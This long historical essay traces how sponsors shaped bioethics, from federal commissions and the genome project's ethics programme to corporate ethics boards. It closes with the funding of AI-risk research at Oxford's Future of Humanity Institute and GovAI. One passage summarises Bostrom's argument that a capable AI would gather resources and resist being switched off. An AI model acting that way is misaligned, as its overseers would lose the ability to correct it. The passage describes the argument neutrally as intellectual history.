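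In a project summary for the Louisville Institute, Evans attributed the decline of religious arguments in bioethics to "the shift from voluntary sector to state institutions" as the source of the field's funding and legitimacy. The institute, which supports research on American religion, had given him a dissertation fellowship and so helped pay for a leading explanation of that decline. It seems to have selected a project that matched its interests, which is not evidence for or against the explanation.

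### Objections to Evans

Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, called the book excellent if imperfect. Paul Root Wolpe worked at the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Bioethics, so he was defending his own profession, but his main complaint is serious. Evans sorted writers into professions and did not count people who argued about ultimate ends as bioethicists. This excluded Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom nearly all bioethicists regard as founders of their field, and Leon Kass, who was then chairing a presidential bioethics council. If the label depends on how a person argues, the finding that bioethicists argue thinly is partly true by definition. This criticism applies less to Evans's account of the commissions, which rests on their writings and on interviews.

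Wolpe also doubted that the commissions invented the thin style. He saw little difference between their language and that of the Nuremberg Code, which came out of the trials of Nazi doctors, or the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964. Doctors wrote the Helsinki declaration for themselves and didn't have to satisfy American officials. He thought that commissions in a liberal democracy should probably stay away from ultimate ends, which people can debate in newspapers, in churches and at work. On this point he accepts much of what Evans describes but disagrees that it's a loss.

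Evans later proposed a remedy that partly addresses this point. According to a Commonweal review of his 2012 book, he wanted social scientists to find out which values citizens apply to new technologies, and bioethicists to weigh those values as they now weigh the four principles. The proposal would keep bioethicists' method but take its ends from the public.

The philosopher Juho Ritola, who reviewed *Playing God?* in 2003, thought that some arguments may have disappeared because they were unclear, such as the objection to playing God. If any interference with nature counts as playing God, people do it every day, and if only supernatural acts count, nobody can. He also pointed out that Evans sometimes treats thick argument as limited to people who judge acts by their intrinsic rightness, when someone who cares only about consequences can argue about ends just as well. Bioethics also grew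 up alongside a general revival of applied ethics, which had its own causes in philosophy and in the activism of the 1960s, so the decline of the theologians may owe something to changes in universities that the commissions did not cause.

The commission's membership also complicates Evans's account. Karen Lebacqz, one of its two ethicists, was, like Childress, a professor of Christian ethics. Both stayed in bioethics when it adopted secular principles, which Childress helped to write. Evans can answer that he is describing a form of argument, and that religious thinkers could stay if they stopped giving religious reasons.

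Beauchamp's recollections do not quite match Evans's account either. He described commissioners who settled on three words, left a new staff member to work out what they meant, and expected their other reports to matter more. According to Childress and Kahn, scholars still debate whether the commission reached its conclusions about vulnerable groups by applying principles or by comparing cases. If it compared cases, principlism became the field's method only later.

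But Evans needs to show only that officials adopted the principles because they were convenient, whatever the commissioners intended. Beauchamp did not know who had put the principles into the regulations, but he guessed much the same and called the report "a convenient tool". He also remembered no more than five or six scholarly articles criticizing the report in its first five or six years, so its authority did not come from winning a debate among scholars. Officials are a plausible source of that authority, though none of these sources documents an official choosing the principles for the reasons Evans gives.

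### Committees, courses and credentials

In *Squelching moral debate*, a favourable review in a Christian magazine, Lammers (2002) noted that Evans's book left out bioethicists who work in hospitals. Most people who came to use the principles worked in hospitals or on review boards.

Government created some of this demand directly. The National Research Act required every institution that applied for federal health research money to have a review board. The National Commission also asked philosophers and theologians for papers, though some of them had little training in medical ethics. LeRoy Walters of the Kennedy Institute said in an HHS oral history interview that he had written his doctoral dissertation on just war theory, when nobody offered courses in medical ethics. He had published an article on fetal research, so the commission asked him for a position paper when it took up that topic.

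The President's Commission employed about twenty staff at a time. Congress again divided the seats by profession, and the U.S. Code (2008) lists three for researchers, three for people distinguished in medical practice and five for other fields, among them ethics, theology and law. By policy, the commission made few specific recommendations, and mostly set out mainstream views. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the commission's most influential report was probably the one on when patients may forgo life-sustaining treatment, which it undertook on its own initiative.

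The commission also published a model law for setting up hospital ethics committees, which advise on difficult cases. Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, thinks this had a dramatic effect. A 1983 survey of more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds found committees in only 4.3% of them. Most of these dated from around 1977, the year after a New Jersey court ruled on whether Karen Quinlan, a permanently unconscious young woman, could be taken off a ventilator. By 1985 the figure was 60%. The rise is so steep that the two counts may not have covered comparable hospitals, and fear of the courts also pushed hospitals to set up committees. But committees clearly became more common, and in 1988 the main accrediting body for hospitals began to require a committee or an equivalent.

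Jonsen observed that people on a pathology committee know its purpose, whereas the new ethics committees were told to think about ethics with little to guide them beyond the AMA's brief code. Their members included nurses, doctors and social workers who had never studied philosophy. They could learn what to consider from a book by Beauchamp and Childress.

Most medical schools had introduced required ethics courses since 1972, and they also needed a textbook at this time. In 1998 the Association of American Medical Colleges made knowledge of the "theories and principles" of ethical decision-making a goal for every accredited school, and all 59 schools in a 2008 survey required an ethics course. Baker concludes that committee members and students learned to think in terms of the four principles because this was the book available when the requirement arrived.

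His explanation competes with Evans's. If principlism succeeded mainly because of officials, it should be weaker where they have little say, such as in medical school lectures. Evans extends his theory to hospitals, arguing that they are also bureaucracies and need decisions they can defend. This is reasonable, but the theory becomes harder to test if it covers every large organisation. The two explanations may also be compatible, since the commission made Beauchamp's principles official at the same time as the textbook made them teachable.

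By 1993 about twenty American universities offered degrees in bioethics, with very different curricula, and tens of thousands of people sat on review boards or ethics committees. The Office of Technology Assessment said that no single profession could represent the field. People became bioethicists through some mixture of publishing, holding a post at a centre and sitting on a committee. An influential textbook for hospital consultants, by Jonsen and two colleagues, included a table of the principles on stiff card for readers to carry in a pocket on the ward.

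A formal credential came much later, in 2018, when the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities began to certify healthcare ethics consultants, who advise staff and families on particular cases. Candidates need a bachelor's degree in any subject and 400 hours of relevant experience, and they must pass a multiple-choice exam. The certificate is for hospital work and is not required for advising a president.

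### When officials already disagree

The four principles are least useful when people disagree about whom they protect. Citing the duty to avoid harm cannot settle whether a doctor may use tissue from an aborted fetus, because people disagree about whether that duty covers the fetus. In the 1980s, American officials often decided such questions without ethics experts or overruled the experts.

The health department set up an Ethics Advisory Board in 1978 and disbanded it in 1980, although the department's own regulations required the board to review research on in vitro fertilization before the department could fund it. The NIH estimated that scientists held back more than 100 grant applications over the next seven years because there was no board to review them. Congress later created its own committee, which first met in September 1988, less than a week before its authority was due to expire.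 Senators, divided over abortion, then deadlocked on the choice of a chairman, and the committee closed in 1989 without issuing a report.

In 1988 an NIH panel on transplants of fetal tissue voted 17 to 4 to allow federal funding with safeguards, and the NIH director agreed. The health secretary extended the ban on funding anyway, and it lasted until President Clinton lifted it in 1993. Evans's theory explains why officials want neutral-sounding advice when they need to justify a decision to a divided public, but it explains less about officials who have already taken a side.

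The European Commission, the executive body of what became the European Union, wanted a strong biotechnology industry, but many citizens distrusted genetic engineering and the member states disagreed about it, with Germany generally more hostile than Britain. Moral questions were mostly the responsibility of national governments. In 1991 the Commission appointed a six-member Group of Advisers on the Ethical Implications of Biotechnology, which included scientists, lawyers, philosophers and theologians. After criticism from the European Parliament, it replaced the group in 1997 with the European Group on Ethics, which advises on all of science and technology. When a proposed directive touches on values, legislators must take the new group's opinions into account.

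Critics say that these advisers neutralised divisive political conflicts by turning them into subjects for expert opinion. The legal scholar Mariachiara Tallacchini has described the first group as a tool of political integration, because it allowed the member states' differing moral views and laws to coexist. The European advisers helped an institution with little moral authority to legislate, whereas the American commission had restrained scientists after a scandal. The Europeans also continued to include theologians, and relied more on their members' judgement than on a published method. This is roughly what Evans would expect, since he follows the historian Theodore Porter in thinking that Americans insist on rules because they distrust their officials.

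It is less clear that the conflicts went away. Between 1998 and 2004 the EU approved no new genetically modified crops, because several governments refused to cooperate. The advisers may have calmed arguments in Brussels but had little effect on voters. The Commission still used the model again for artificial intelligence in 2018.

In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced limits on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research and the creation of a President's Council on Bioethics. The Council succeeded Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which had run since 1996. Bush chose Leon Kass, a physician and writer who had long opposed human cloning, as chairman. The members included Gilbert Meilaender, a theologian who had studied under Paul Ramsey at Princeton, according to Pew Research Center's *Bioethics and Human Nature*. Lammers noticed at once that some members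 asked the kind of questions whose absence Evans regretted. In 2003 the Council published a long study of the use of biotechnology to improve healthy people, a subject close to the one scientists and theologians had debated in the 1960s.

A commission can therefore debate ends even when it reports to a president, if the president appoints people who want to. Evans's theory treats the audience as the most important factor, but the Council's example suggests that who picks the members matters at least as much. Still, as Evans's theory predicts, the Council could not present its conclusions as values that everyone already held, and its opponents treated them as the president's. In 2004 the White House dropped Elizabeth Blackburn, a cell biologist who supported embryo research, and she publicly accused the Council of distorting the science. Some established bioethicists organised in response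 under the name "Progressive Bioethics", a movement that *Bioethics and Culture* discusses as one attempt to reorient the field. President Obama closed the Council in 2009. His spokesman described it as philosophically inclined and promised that its successor would offer practical policy options.

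## Ethics research paid for by the science it examines, 1988 to 2010

By 2009, when Obama closed Bush's council on bioethics, many American bioethicists were getting steadier funding from sponsors of the science they studied. The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA, ran from 1990 to 2003, and its American planners expected to spend about $3 billion. They reserved part of the budget for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications, known as ELSI. Biotechnology companies were also appointing ethics boards and hiring bioethicists as consultants. These sponsors wanted the science to go ahead and were paying people who might object to it.

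### A share of the genome budget

James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, announced the ELSI plan in the autumn of 1988, at the press conference that introduced him as head of genome research at the NIH. He said that people were afraid of genetic knowledge and that "we should devote real money to discussing these issues". Members of Congress already worried that insurers and employers would misuse genetic information. In an early assessment of the programme, the science policy consultant Hanna (1995) noted that some people thought Watson wise to act before Congress regulated too soon. Others called the money an "unavoidable political tax". When the Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, hesitated to fund ethics as well, Watson warned that Congress would "chop your head off".

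Accounts usually put the share of genome funding set aside for ethics research at 3 to 5%, because it varied by agency and year. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the NIH's genome centre began at 3% and reached 5% in 1991, while the Department of Energy stayed at 3%. In 1993 Congress required the NIH centre to spend "not less than 5 percent". The NIH share was only $1.57 million in 1990, but by the end of fiscal year 1999 the two agencies had spent more than $76 million. Muehlhauser estimated all the early foundation money in bioethics at $10 million to $20 million, though prices had roughly tripled between the two periods.

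Scholars applied for the money much as biologists did. NIH staff sent each proposal to a panel that could include philosophers, lawyers, theologians, genetic counsellors and geneticists, and the genome centre's advisory council then reviewed it. The panel changed with each proposal, so in Hanna's view nobody had an overall picture of the research. The first grants, worth nearly $900,000, went to eight white men at universities and policy organisations, all of whom had already published on the subjects of their proposals. By September 1991 the centre had paid for 25 projects and ten conferences.

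A separate working group of seven, led by the psychologist Nancy Wexler, suggested research topics and tried to develop policy. Watson insisted on including Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist who was sceptical of the whole project. But the members were temporary consultants, and the director of the genome centre could replace them.

### Consequences, but not the project itself

The centre's 1990 call for proposals listed nine topics, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, genetic counselling, reproductive decisions, commercialisation and the history of eugenics. All nine presupposed that the sequencing would go ahead, and none covered whether the sequence was worth $3 billion, how fast to proceed, or what other research would lose money to it. Bioethicists worried at the time that the grants would direct their attention "downstream", from the project to its applications,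 or leave them professionally indebted to the project.

Congress began paying for genome research in fiscal year 1988, before anyone could apply for an ELSI grant, so the programme could hardly have informed the decision to start. But the project's effect on science was still an open question, and Hanna found no evidence that the working group had ever addressed it directly. Although commercialisation was on the list, she found only one grant on it, $100,000 in 1992 to study ties between universities and industry in genetics. Disputes over patents on DNA fragments and over conflicts of interest at the genome centre later contributed to Watson's resignation. One member of the working group told Hanna that they had assumed other staff were handling commercial questions, so the subject could be neglected without anyone suppressing it.

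The form of the grants probably mattered too. In 2000 a group that reviewed the research for the two agencies found very few legal, philosophical, theological, sociological or economic analyses, and thought the NIH's standard project grant might be responsible.

Lori Andrews, a law professor who succeeded Wexler, gave a less innocent explanation. She reported that Watson had told a meeting on genetics policy that he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews published this after resigning in a dispute with Watson's successor, and Watson may have been joking. The remark does not fit his appointment of Beckwith, or his urging the working group to go beyond its original role and seek money for trials of genetic screening. People who had worked with him on the programme told Hanna that he believed in it. Jean McEwen, who later directed the programme, told the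 National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which the NIH centre had become, that ELSI had begun "almost as an afterthought".

### No route into policy

The cystic fibrosis screening trials show how slowly research grants could answer a policy question. A new test could identify healthy people who carried a gene for the disease and might pass it on, and the working group wanted to know how carriers would cope with the news before doctors offered the test widely. It held a workshop in September 1990, and eight institutions shared $1 million to begin work in 1992. In August 1992, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that screening was already becoming routine. By early 1993 the test was much cheaper and more accurate, and much of the debate had died down. The National Cancer Institute later followed the trials' precedent of measuring psychological effects alongside medical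 safety.

The group could move faster when it addressed officials directly. In April 1991 it asked the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law to protect people with genes that predispose them to disease. The agency adopted none of its recommendations. A House committee reported in 1992 that "there is no existing policy process that will use the results". The committee wanted an independent advisory commission, paid for with some of the grant money.

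The working group came closest to acting as a commission, and this led to conflict with the genome centre. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed its plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned. She accused the centre of interfering with the group's budget and positions, and Collins of beginning to "stack" its membership with a genome scientist. Collins denied stopping members from expressing opinions, but said the group's autonomy was limited because it was not a free-standing commission. After an outside review that Collins had helped to commission, the remaining members resigned too. Dolan and colleagues point out that other federal committees took over some of the policy work, so the change can also be read as a transfer of that work. But the working group's successors at the genome centre mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities.

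Dolan and colleagues, who are linked to a centre that NHGRI funds, make a reasonable case for the programme. They write that before the programme began, there was virtually no literature on how to think about the social effects of a new technology. ELSI researchers have since produced thousands of publications and trained successive cohorts of scholars. Any American scholar could apply for the money, and the programme long outlasted the working group, whereas commissions came and went with presidents.

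They also credit ELSI research with contributing to law. An ELSI task force published its report on genetics and insurance in May 1993, and its recommendations went to the White House group planning President Clinton's health reform. Clinton's health bill failed, but a 1996 act barred health insurers from treating a genetic predisposition as an existing illness, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 gave wider protection. ELSI findings also informed a report that was used as evidence in the case in which the Supreme Court ruled against Myriad Genetics over its gene patents.

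It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without ELSI. Congress's own analysts and insurance trade associations were studying genetic discrimination in the same years. Laws against discrimination also suited the programme's sponsor, since people who fear for their insurance may refuse a genetic test. This suggests that ethics research had the best chance of influencing policy where the public and the genome scientists wanted the same thing.

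### What company boards could see, publish and stop

Companies began to seek ethical advice in the 1990s, when their research raised questions about cloning, embryos and genetic tests. In *Assessing Corporate Bioethics*, Brian (2012) studied three of their boards through interviews. Advanced Cell Technology, which worked on cloning and wanted to derive stem cells from human embryos, set up its Ethics Advisory Board in 2000. The chief executive recruited a philosopher, who chose the other members, including scientists, clinicians and a community member, on the model of a hospital's review board.

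Members could see the company's plans for research on embryos and stem cells, and they commented on its publicity. They could not veto an experiment, but they were unpaid and free to write about the company or speak to the press if they thought it was behaving unethically. Brian calls this the "power of the pen". The board met when the company had a question for it, so the company largely controlled the agenda. No scientist or executive then at the company would speak to Brian, and she relied mainly on the members' own accounts of their influence.

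Geron, which financed early research on human embryonic stem cells, formed an ethics board in the late 1990s. Its members included Karen Lebacqz, who had helped write the Belmont principles. The board could publish, and in 1999 it set out its ethical conditions for stem cell research in the *Hastings Center Report*. It is less clear what access the board had to the laboratory, and there is no public evidence that it could stop an experiment.

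SmithKline Beecham kept its ethics board secret, so the board cannot have been public relations, as critics often say such boards are. Its members, distinguished academics, met from the mid-1990s to discuss the ethics of genetics in general, and they made no recommendations. The company decided not to develop genetic tests for conditions without a decent treatment, but Brian could not establish whether the board influenced that decision. Eli Lilly's committee consisted mostly of employees, with two outside bioethicists as paid consultants.

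Lilly also gave money to independent centres, including $25,000 a year to the Hastings Center, which was the center's largest corporate donation. In 2000 the *Hastings Center Report* published a special issue on Prozac, Lilly's antidepressant, with several articles worried about overprescription. Lilly then withdrew its annual gift and gave the issue as its reason. Elliott, who helped organise the issue and wrote for it, described the episode in *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001). Some of his colleagues were encouraged that the editors had published regardless of the sponsor. Others thought that editors who faced such a choice often enough would eventually choose the money.

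### The 2002 task force and its critics

Embarrassed by press coverage of these payments, the two main American bioethics societies convened a task force on consulting for companies. *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubler and colleagues, 2002), the task force's report, appeared without the societies' endorsement. According to Carl Elliott, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota's bioethics centre, writing in the London Review of Books, the report approved of consulting for profit and of bioethicists advertising their services, because companies needed to become more ethically aware and lacked the staff to do it alone. Eight of the ten task force members had done such consulting, but they "felt no need" to name their clients or their fees, although the journal that published the report required it.

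At least one member, Laurie Zoloth, had stricter views. Interviewed for *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves*, she said it was extremely important for consultants to disclose whom they had worked for and how. She said they should also work with colleagues or an ethics committee and regard themselves as responsible to society. She did not think payment was the main problem, since hospitals, universities and foundations pay ethicists too. Consultants who work for nothing still gain access to powerful people and secret knowledge, which can help their careers.

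Outside the task force, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, urged more than 125 bioethics organisations and journals to disclose their company ties. Elliott thought disclosure would only make the payments look normal. He compared bioethicists to judges, who would lose the public's trust if litigants paid them, even if every payment was disclosed and no verdict changed. He also thought a payment could be wrong without changing the recipient's conduct, as when a policeman takes a bribe but still writes the ticket.

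The business ethicist Thomas Donaldson had compared ethics consultants to auditors, who also take companies' money but stay honest to protect their reputations. Elliott replied that another accountant can check an audit against the books, but nobody can check whether an ethicist changed her mind for a good reason or for money. His reply seems right about individual opinions but less convincing about a body of work, because readers can at least compare what consultants published before and after a company hired them.

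Disclosure also fails to reveal a selection effect. Rasmussen (2006) explained in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations* that a company can read the literature, find a bioethicist who already agrees with its plans, and ask for an honest opinion. The bioethicist may never know why the company called. A disclosure note identifies who paid the author, but not which ethicists the company passed over.

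Elliott wrote that he had never read an industry-funded ethics article that criticised its funder. His friends who consulted told him they had prevented unethical practices, but confidentiality agreements kept them from giving examples. A writer for the blog Bioethics Today answered that there was no evidence of industry steering the field, and that Elliott ignored how much drug companies funded nearly every institution where bioethicists worked. But if nearly every institution had such funding, there were few unfunded bioethicists to compare with the others.

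### Conditions for some independence

None of these arrangements made paid advisers fully independent, but some left them freer than others. The following conditions can apply to any ethics work a company pays for, and the first two are the easiest for outsiders to check.

- Advisers may publish criticism without the sponsor's permission. Advanced Cell Technology's board had this right. An agreement that protects trade secrets is compatible with it, but one that covers the company's conduct is not.
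- The sponsor cannot dismiss advisers, or add members, because of their opinions. Elliott once sat on a psychiatric hospital's review board, where he objected to drug trials that gave placebos to severely ill patients. The board approved many of them anyway, and the hospital later dissolved it and appointed new members. Members of commercial review boards often have no fixed term at all.
- Advisers see plans before the sponsor has committed itself, and they may question whether to do the work as well as how. They can also raise subjects the sponsor has not asked about.
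- Someone other than the sponsor chooses at least some of the advisers, or the sponsor knowingly appoints a critic, as Watson did with Beckwith.
- The fee does not depend on the advice, and the adviser can afford to lose it. Jon Hendrix, a consultant to two hospital systems, took a flat rate from a hospital foundation and felt free to challenge the hospitals' decisions. Stock options, which one bioethicist told the press he accepted from a biotechnology company, fail this test because their value rises with the company's success.
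- The public can learn who the advisers are, who pays them and on what terms. Disclosure does not create independence, but without it nobody outside can check the other conditions.
- Somebody with the power to change the work has to answer the advice within a fixed time. Congress imposed such a duty on the health secretary in 1974, and neither the ELSI working group nor the company boards had an equivalent.

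## University institutes and one large donor, 2005 to 2018

In the 1990s, genome scientists paid for ethics research on a project they had already begun. The scholars who first studied the dangers of very advanced AI had no similar sponsor, because few computer scientists in 2005 expected machines to become capable enough to be dangerous. These scholars depended on a handful of rich donors who found the question interesting, and from 2017 mainly on one, Open Philanthropy. The best-known scholars also depended on Oxford University, which gave them standing and later stopped them from hiring.

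### A three-year project

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, had belonged to the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, since the 1990s. Transhumanists hope to use technology to lengthen human lives and enlarge human abilities. By 2001 Bostrom was writing about existential risks, which would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and he counted machine intelligence among them. He learnt that James Martin, a computer entrepreneur, wanted to pay for research on the future, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history drawn largely from interviews with former staff. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for three years.

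Bostrom began with three researchers, and Martin's money alone could not support them. From 2006 to 2008 the European Union paid for work on the ethics of improving human mental abilities. One of the three, Sandberg (2024), recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that they delivered what the project required while protecting time for the questions they cared about. Up to 2016, Martin's school at Oxford supplied 60% of the institute's main funding, the reinsurance company Amlin 20%, and private donors the rest. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers who all used the same models of catastrophe might fail together. An FHI member complained on the web forum LessWrong that staff had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work. Amlin's money changed what the researchers studied while it lasted, though apparently not what they thought important.

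The institute took its central idea from philosophy. Bostrom and Sandberg both lodged with Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher whose work helped inspire longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is the main moral task of our time. Bostrom argued that the future could contain so many happy lives that losing it would outweigh almost any harm to people now alive. By this reasoning, a small chance of extinction may deserve more attention than a certain but limited injustice.

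FHI gained readers and recruits through online forums. In 2006 its staff helped to start Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality from which LessWrong grew. FHI also drew on effective altruism in choosing its questions. Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, worked at the institute, and in 2016 the staff described their questions as "critically important", "unduly neglected" and open to some useful answer. Effective altruists use almost the same test to choose causes. Sandberg writes that FHI also influenced the movement, which took its interest in existential risk partly from the institute.

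Bostrom also chose people carefully. Dismissing staff at Oxford was nearly impossible, so he offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them. Sandberg sees this as an advantage because it kept people who loved the work and lost the careerists. Newcomers also stayed only if the existing staff thought they fitted in, which created a selection effect.

The turn to AI seems to have come from the staff rather than a donor. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. Demis Hassabis spoke for the newly founded DeepMind at the institute's first AI conference in January 2011, and the institute hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. By then Martin's school was paying for a broad programme of research on long-range technological change, under which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne also produced their much-quoted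 estimate that automation might threaten 47% of jobs.

### From a bestseller to a conference

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) relies on two ideas that he and his colleagues had worked out in academic papers. First, a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals, so an extremely capable one could still pursue something worthless, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Second, almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. Its builders might be unable to correct it later, so they would need to get its goals right in advance. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk praised it publicly and soon donated to FHI.

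Three other organisations shared the concern, and their founders and donors overlapped with Bostrom's circle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the leading writer on LessWrong, had in 2000 founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute was outside any university and owed more to the forums than to any academic discipline. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was among its main early donors. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk began at Cambridge in 2012. Its founders included a philosopher and an astronomer, and it received early money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director. Tallinn also helped to found the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark, who had written a paper with Bostrom on the odds of a doomsday catastrophe.

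The Future of Life Institute used the private conference and the open letter, which physicists had once used against nuclear weapons. In January 2015 it gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico. The letter that followed called for safe and beneficial AI and came with a research agenda. More than 8,000 people signed it, according to Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). Musk gave the institute $10 million that year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants.

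Haydn Belfield, who worked at the Cambridge centre and was describing his own colleagues' success, treated AI researchers as an epistemic community in Haas's sense. He thought they succeeded partly because they entered the debate before anyone had fixed its terms. The letter's wording was broad enough for people to sign it without accepting Bostrom's scenarios, so its 8,000 signatures do not show how many people accepted them. Many AI practitioners still doubted that AI safety contained any real science. FHI's staff responded by publishing at AI conferences, where they needed results that engineers would recognise. This gave the subject a technical credential that the bestseller could not.

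Technical answers would not help if companies or countries skipped the precautions. At the institute, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled teams that compete to build a powerful AI and can go faster by taking less care. If the winner takes everything, each team has a reason to take less care, even though all of them would be safer if none did. This is a problem of institutional design, and in 2017 FHI brought in a political scientist, Allan Dafoe, to work on it.

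### A funder looks for a model

Open Philanthropy began making grants for research on AI's risks in 2015, and it wanted to know how other donors had turned a few scattered researchers into a field. It asked Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute until 2015, to study this. He chose cases mostly because they resembled the field of AI risk as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016 and because good histories of them existed. Open Philanthropy expected to apply the lessons to AI first.

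*New Report on Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) announced the results in April and listed eight fields: bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy. Muehlhauser studied only bioethics thoroughly. His main conclusion was that people had already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and centres, and that these often work. Donors had paid for much of this at Hastings and Georgetown. He also thought the early funders of bioethics "got lucky" in how much their money achieved.

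"Often" deserves some caution, because Muehlhauser started partly from collections of philanthropic success stories, and historians are less likely to write about fields that failed early. He did not count how many donors had paid for fellowships and centres without result.

He drew his most detailed lesson in strategy from the conservative legal movement. Relying on a history by Steven Teles, he described how Henry Manne, a law professor, raised money to teach economics to other law professors and to judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of Manne's seminars. The John M. Olin Foundation then paid for programmes in law and economics at the most prestigious law schools, and others copied them to keep up. Conservative donors had done much worse with regional law firms, which relied on local businessmen who dropped their principles whenever keeping them cost money. In 1980 a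 consultant advised the donors to depend less on business, to move most of the work near Washington and to compete for students in the universities, and many did. Open Philanthropy later paid for fellowships in Washington, though the resemblance does not prove that it took the idea from this example.

Supporters of neoliberalism spent decades cultivating academics and journalists before politicians took up their ideas. Muehlhauser warned that the same plan might fail for a movement without natural backers like the businesses that helped fund neoliberalism and stood to profit from it.

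He drew another warning from cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, two fields that had hardly grown. Cryonics companies preserve bodies at low temperature in the hope that future doctors can revive them, and they had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. Advocates of both wrote for a mass audience before doing much technical work, and they were dismissive of established scientists in neighbouring fields. Chemists and cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue, resented the publicity and kept the newcomers out. According to one cryonicist, who Muehlhauser thought might be biased, cryobiologists changed a professional society's rules to block cryonicists from joining and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. When the United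 States set up a federal nanotechnology programme in 2003, it largely excluded Drexler and paid for more feasible chemistry.

Muehlhauser stressed that he was very uncertain whether hostility had slowed either field. Both may have stayed small because scientists doubted that the ideas would work. Still, the resemblance to AI risk was close. The best-known work on AI risk was a popular bestseller, its supporters on the forums often had little patience with academic habits, and Drexler had worked at FHI since 2011.

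Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. In its first decade, FHI had received a little over £4 million from Martin's school, Amlin and private donors. In 2018 the institute started offering two-year posts to promising young researchers and scholarships to doctoral students, the kind of spending Muehlhauser had found to work.

This match is weak evidence that his study guided the grants. Open Philanthropy was funding AI research two years before he finished, and Sandberg attributes the two-year posts to the institute's own difficulty finding applicants with broad interests. Because the study mainly found that the obvious methods work, a donor who had never read it would probably have made similar grants. A better test would be a decision that few donors would have made without the study, such as refusing to pay for popular books or films about AI risk, but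 a list of grants does not include refusals. In any case, the study's warning about popular outreach came three years after *Superintelligence*.

Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's money as unrestricted and its staff as sharing the institute's aims, which left researchers "free to expand". If that is right, the donor had selected people who already agreed with it, so it did not need to influence anyone.

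### Dafoe's questions

Dafoe started a research group on the global politics of AI in 2016, while he was an assistant professor at Yale. He moved to Oxford in 2017, and his programme there became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) the following year. In the *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe, 2018), he thanked Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute as funders. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity linked to effective altruism (*Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*), he said that FHI had long been thinking about superintelligence, "most notably" in Bostrom's book, and presented his group as the next step.

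*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), which came out of this, defined the field as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". Dafoe asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory expects, within 6 to 24 months, to build systems better than people at such things as persuasion, cyberattack and military strategy, and to consider what the laboratory, governments and the public would need to know by then. He grouped his questions into those about the technology, politics within and between countries, and the ideal outcome.

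- On the technology: which abilities will appear first, and will they come gradually or all at once? How can anyone measure or forecast progress? How much will safety cost in time and money, and could outsiders check that a system is safe?
- On politics within countries: will cheap surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons strengthen dictators? How will governments respond to lost jobs and greater inequality, and what will voters demand?
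- On politics between countries: will a few firms and states take most of the wealth? When might governments seize control of AI research or make it secret? What could start an AI race, how dangerous would it be, and how could countries avoid or end it?
- On the ideal outcome: which values could different peoples agree on, and what kind of institution could protect them without becoming a tyranny or losing control?

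Dafoe gave about five pages to the race and ways out of it, and less than one to public opinion and regulation combined, where he worried about "overly reactive policy and regulation". He admitted that the questions about ideal institutions were the least developed. On the link between inequality and forms of government, he mainly advised scholars to review the existing research.

None of his headings concerned discrimination by automated systems, legal liability for harm, or the rights of people already refused a loan or kept in jail by an algorithm. A footnote cites a technical paper on fair classification as one way to turn ethical principles into instructions for a machine. Yet in 2016 journalists at ProPublica had reported racial inequalities in software that American courts used in pretrial detention decisions, and the story had drawn many researchers to the subject.

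Dafoe said in the preface that he had concentrated on extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who gave them priority, including many effective altruists. He added that he did not necessarily consider those risks the most important. The Belmont Report had also been shaped by its intended readers, since the National Commission cut Kant and Mill from it so that review boards could read it.

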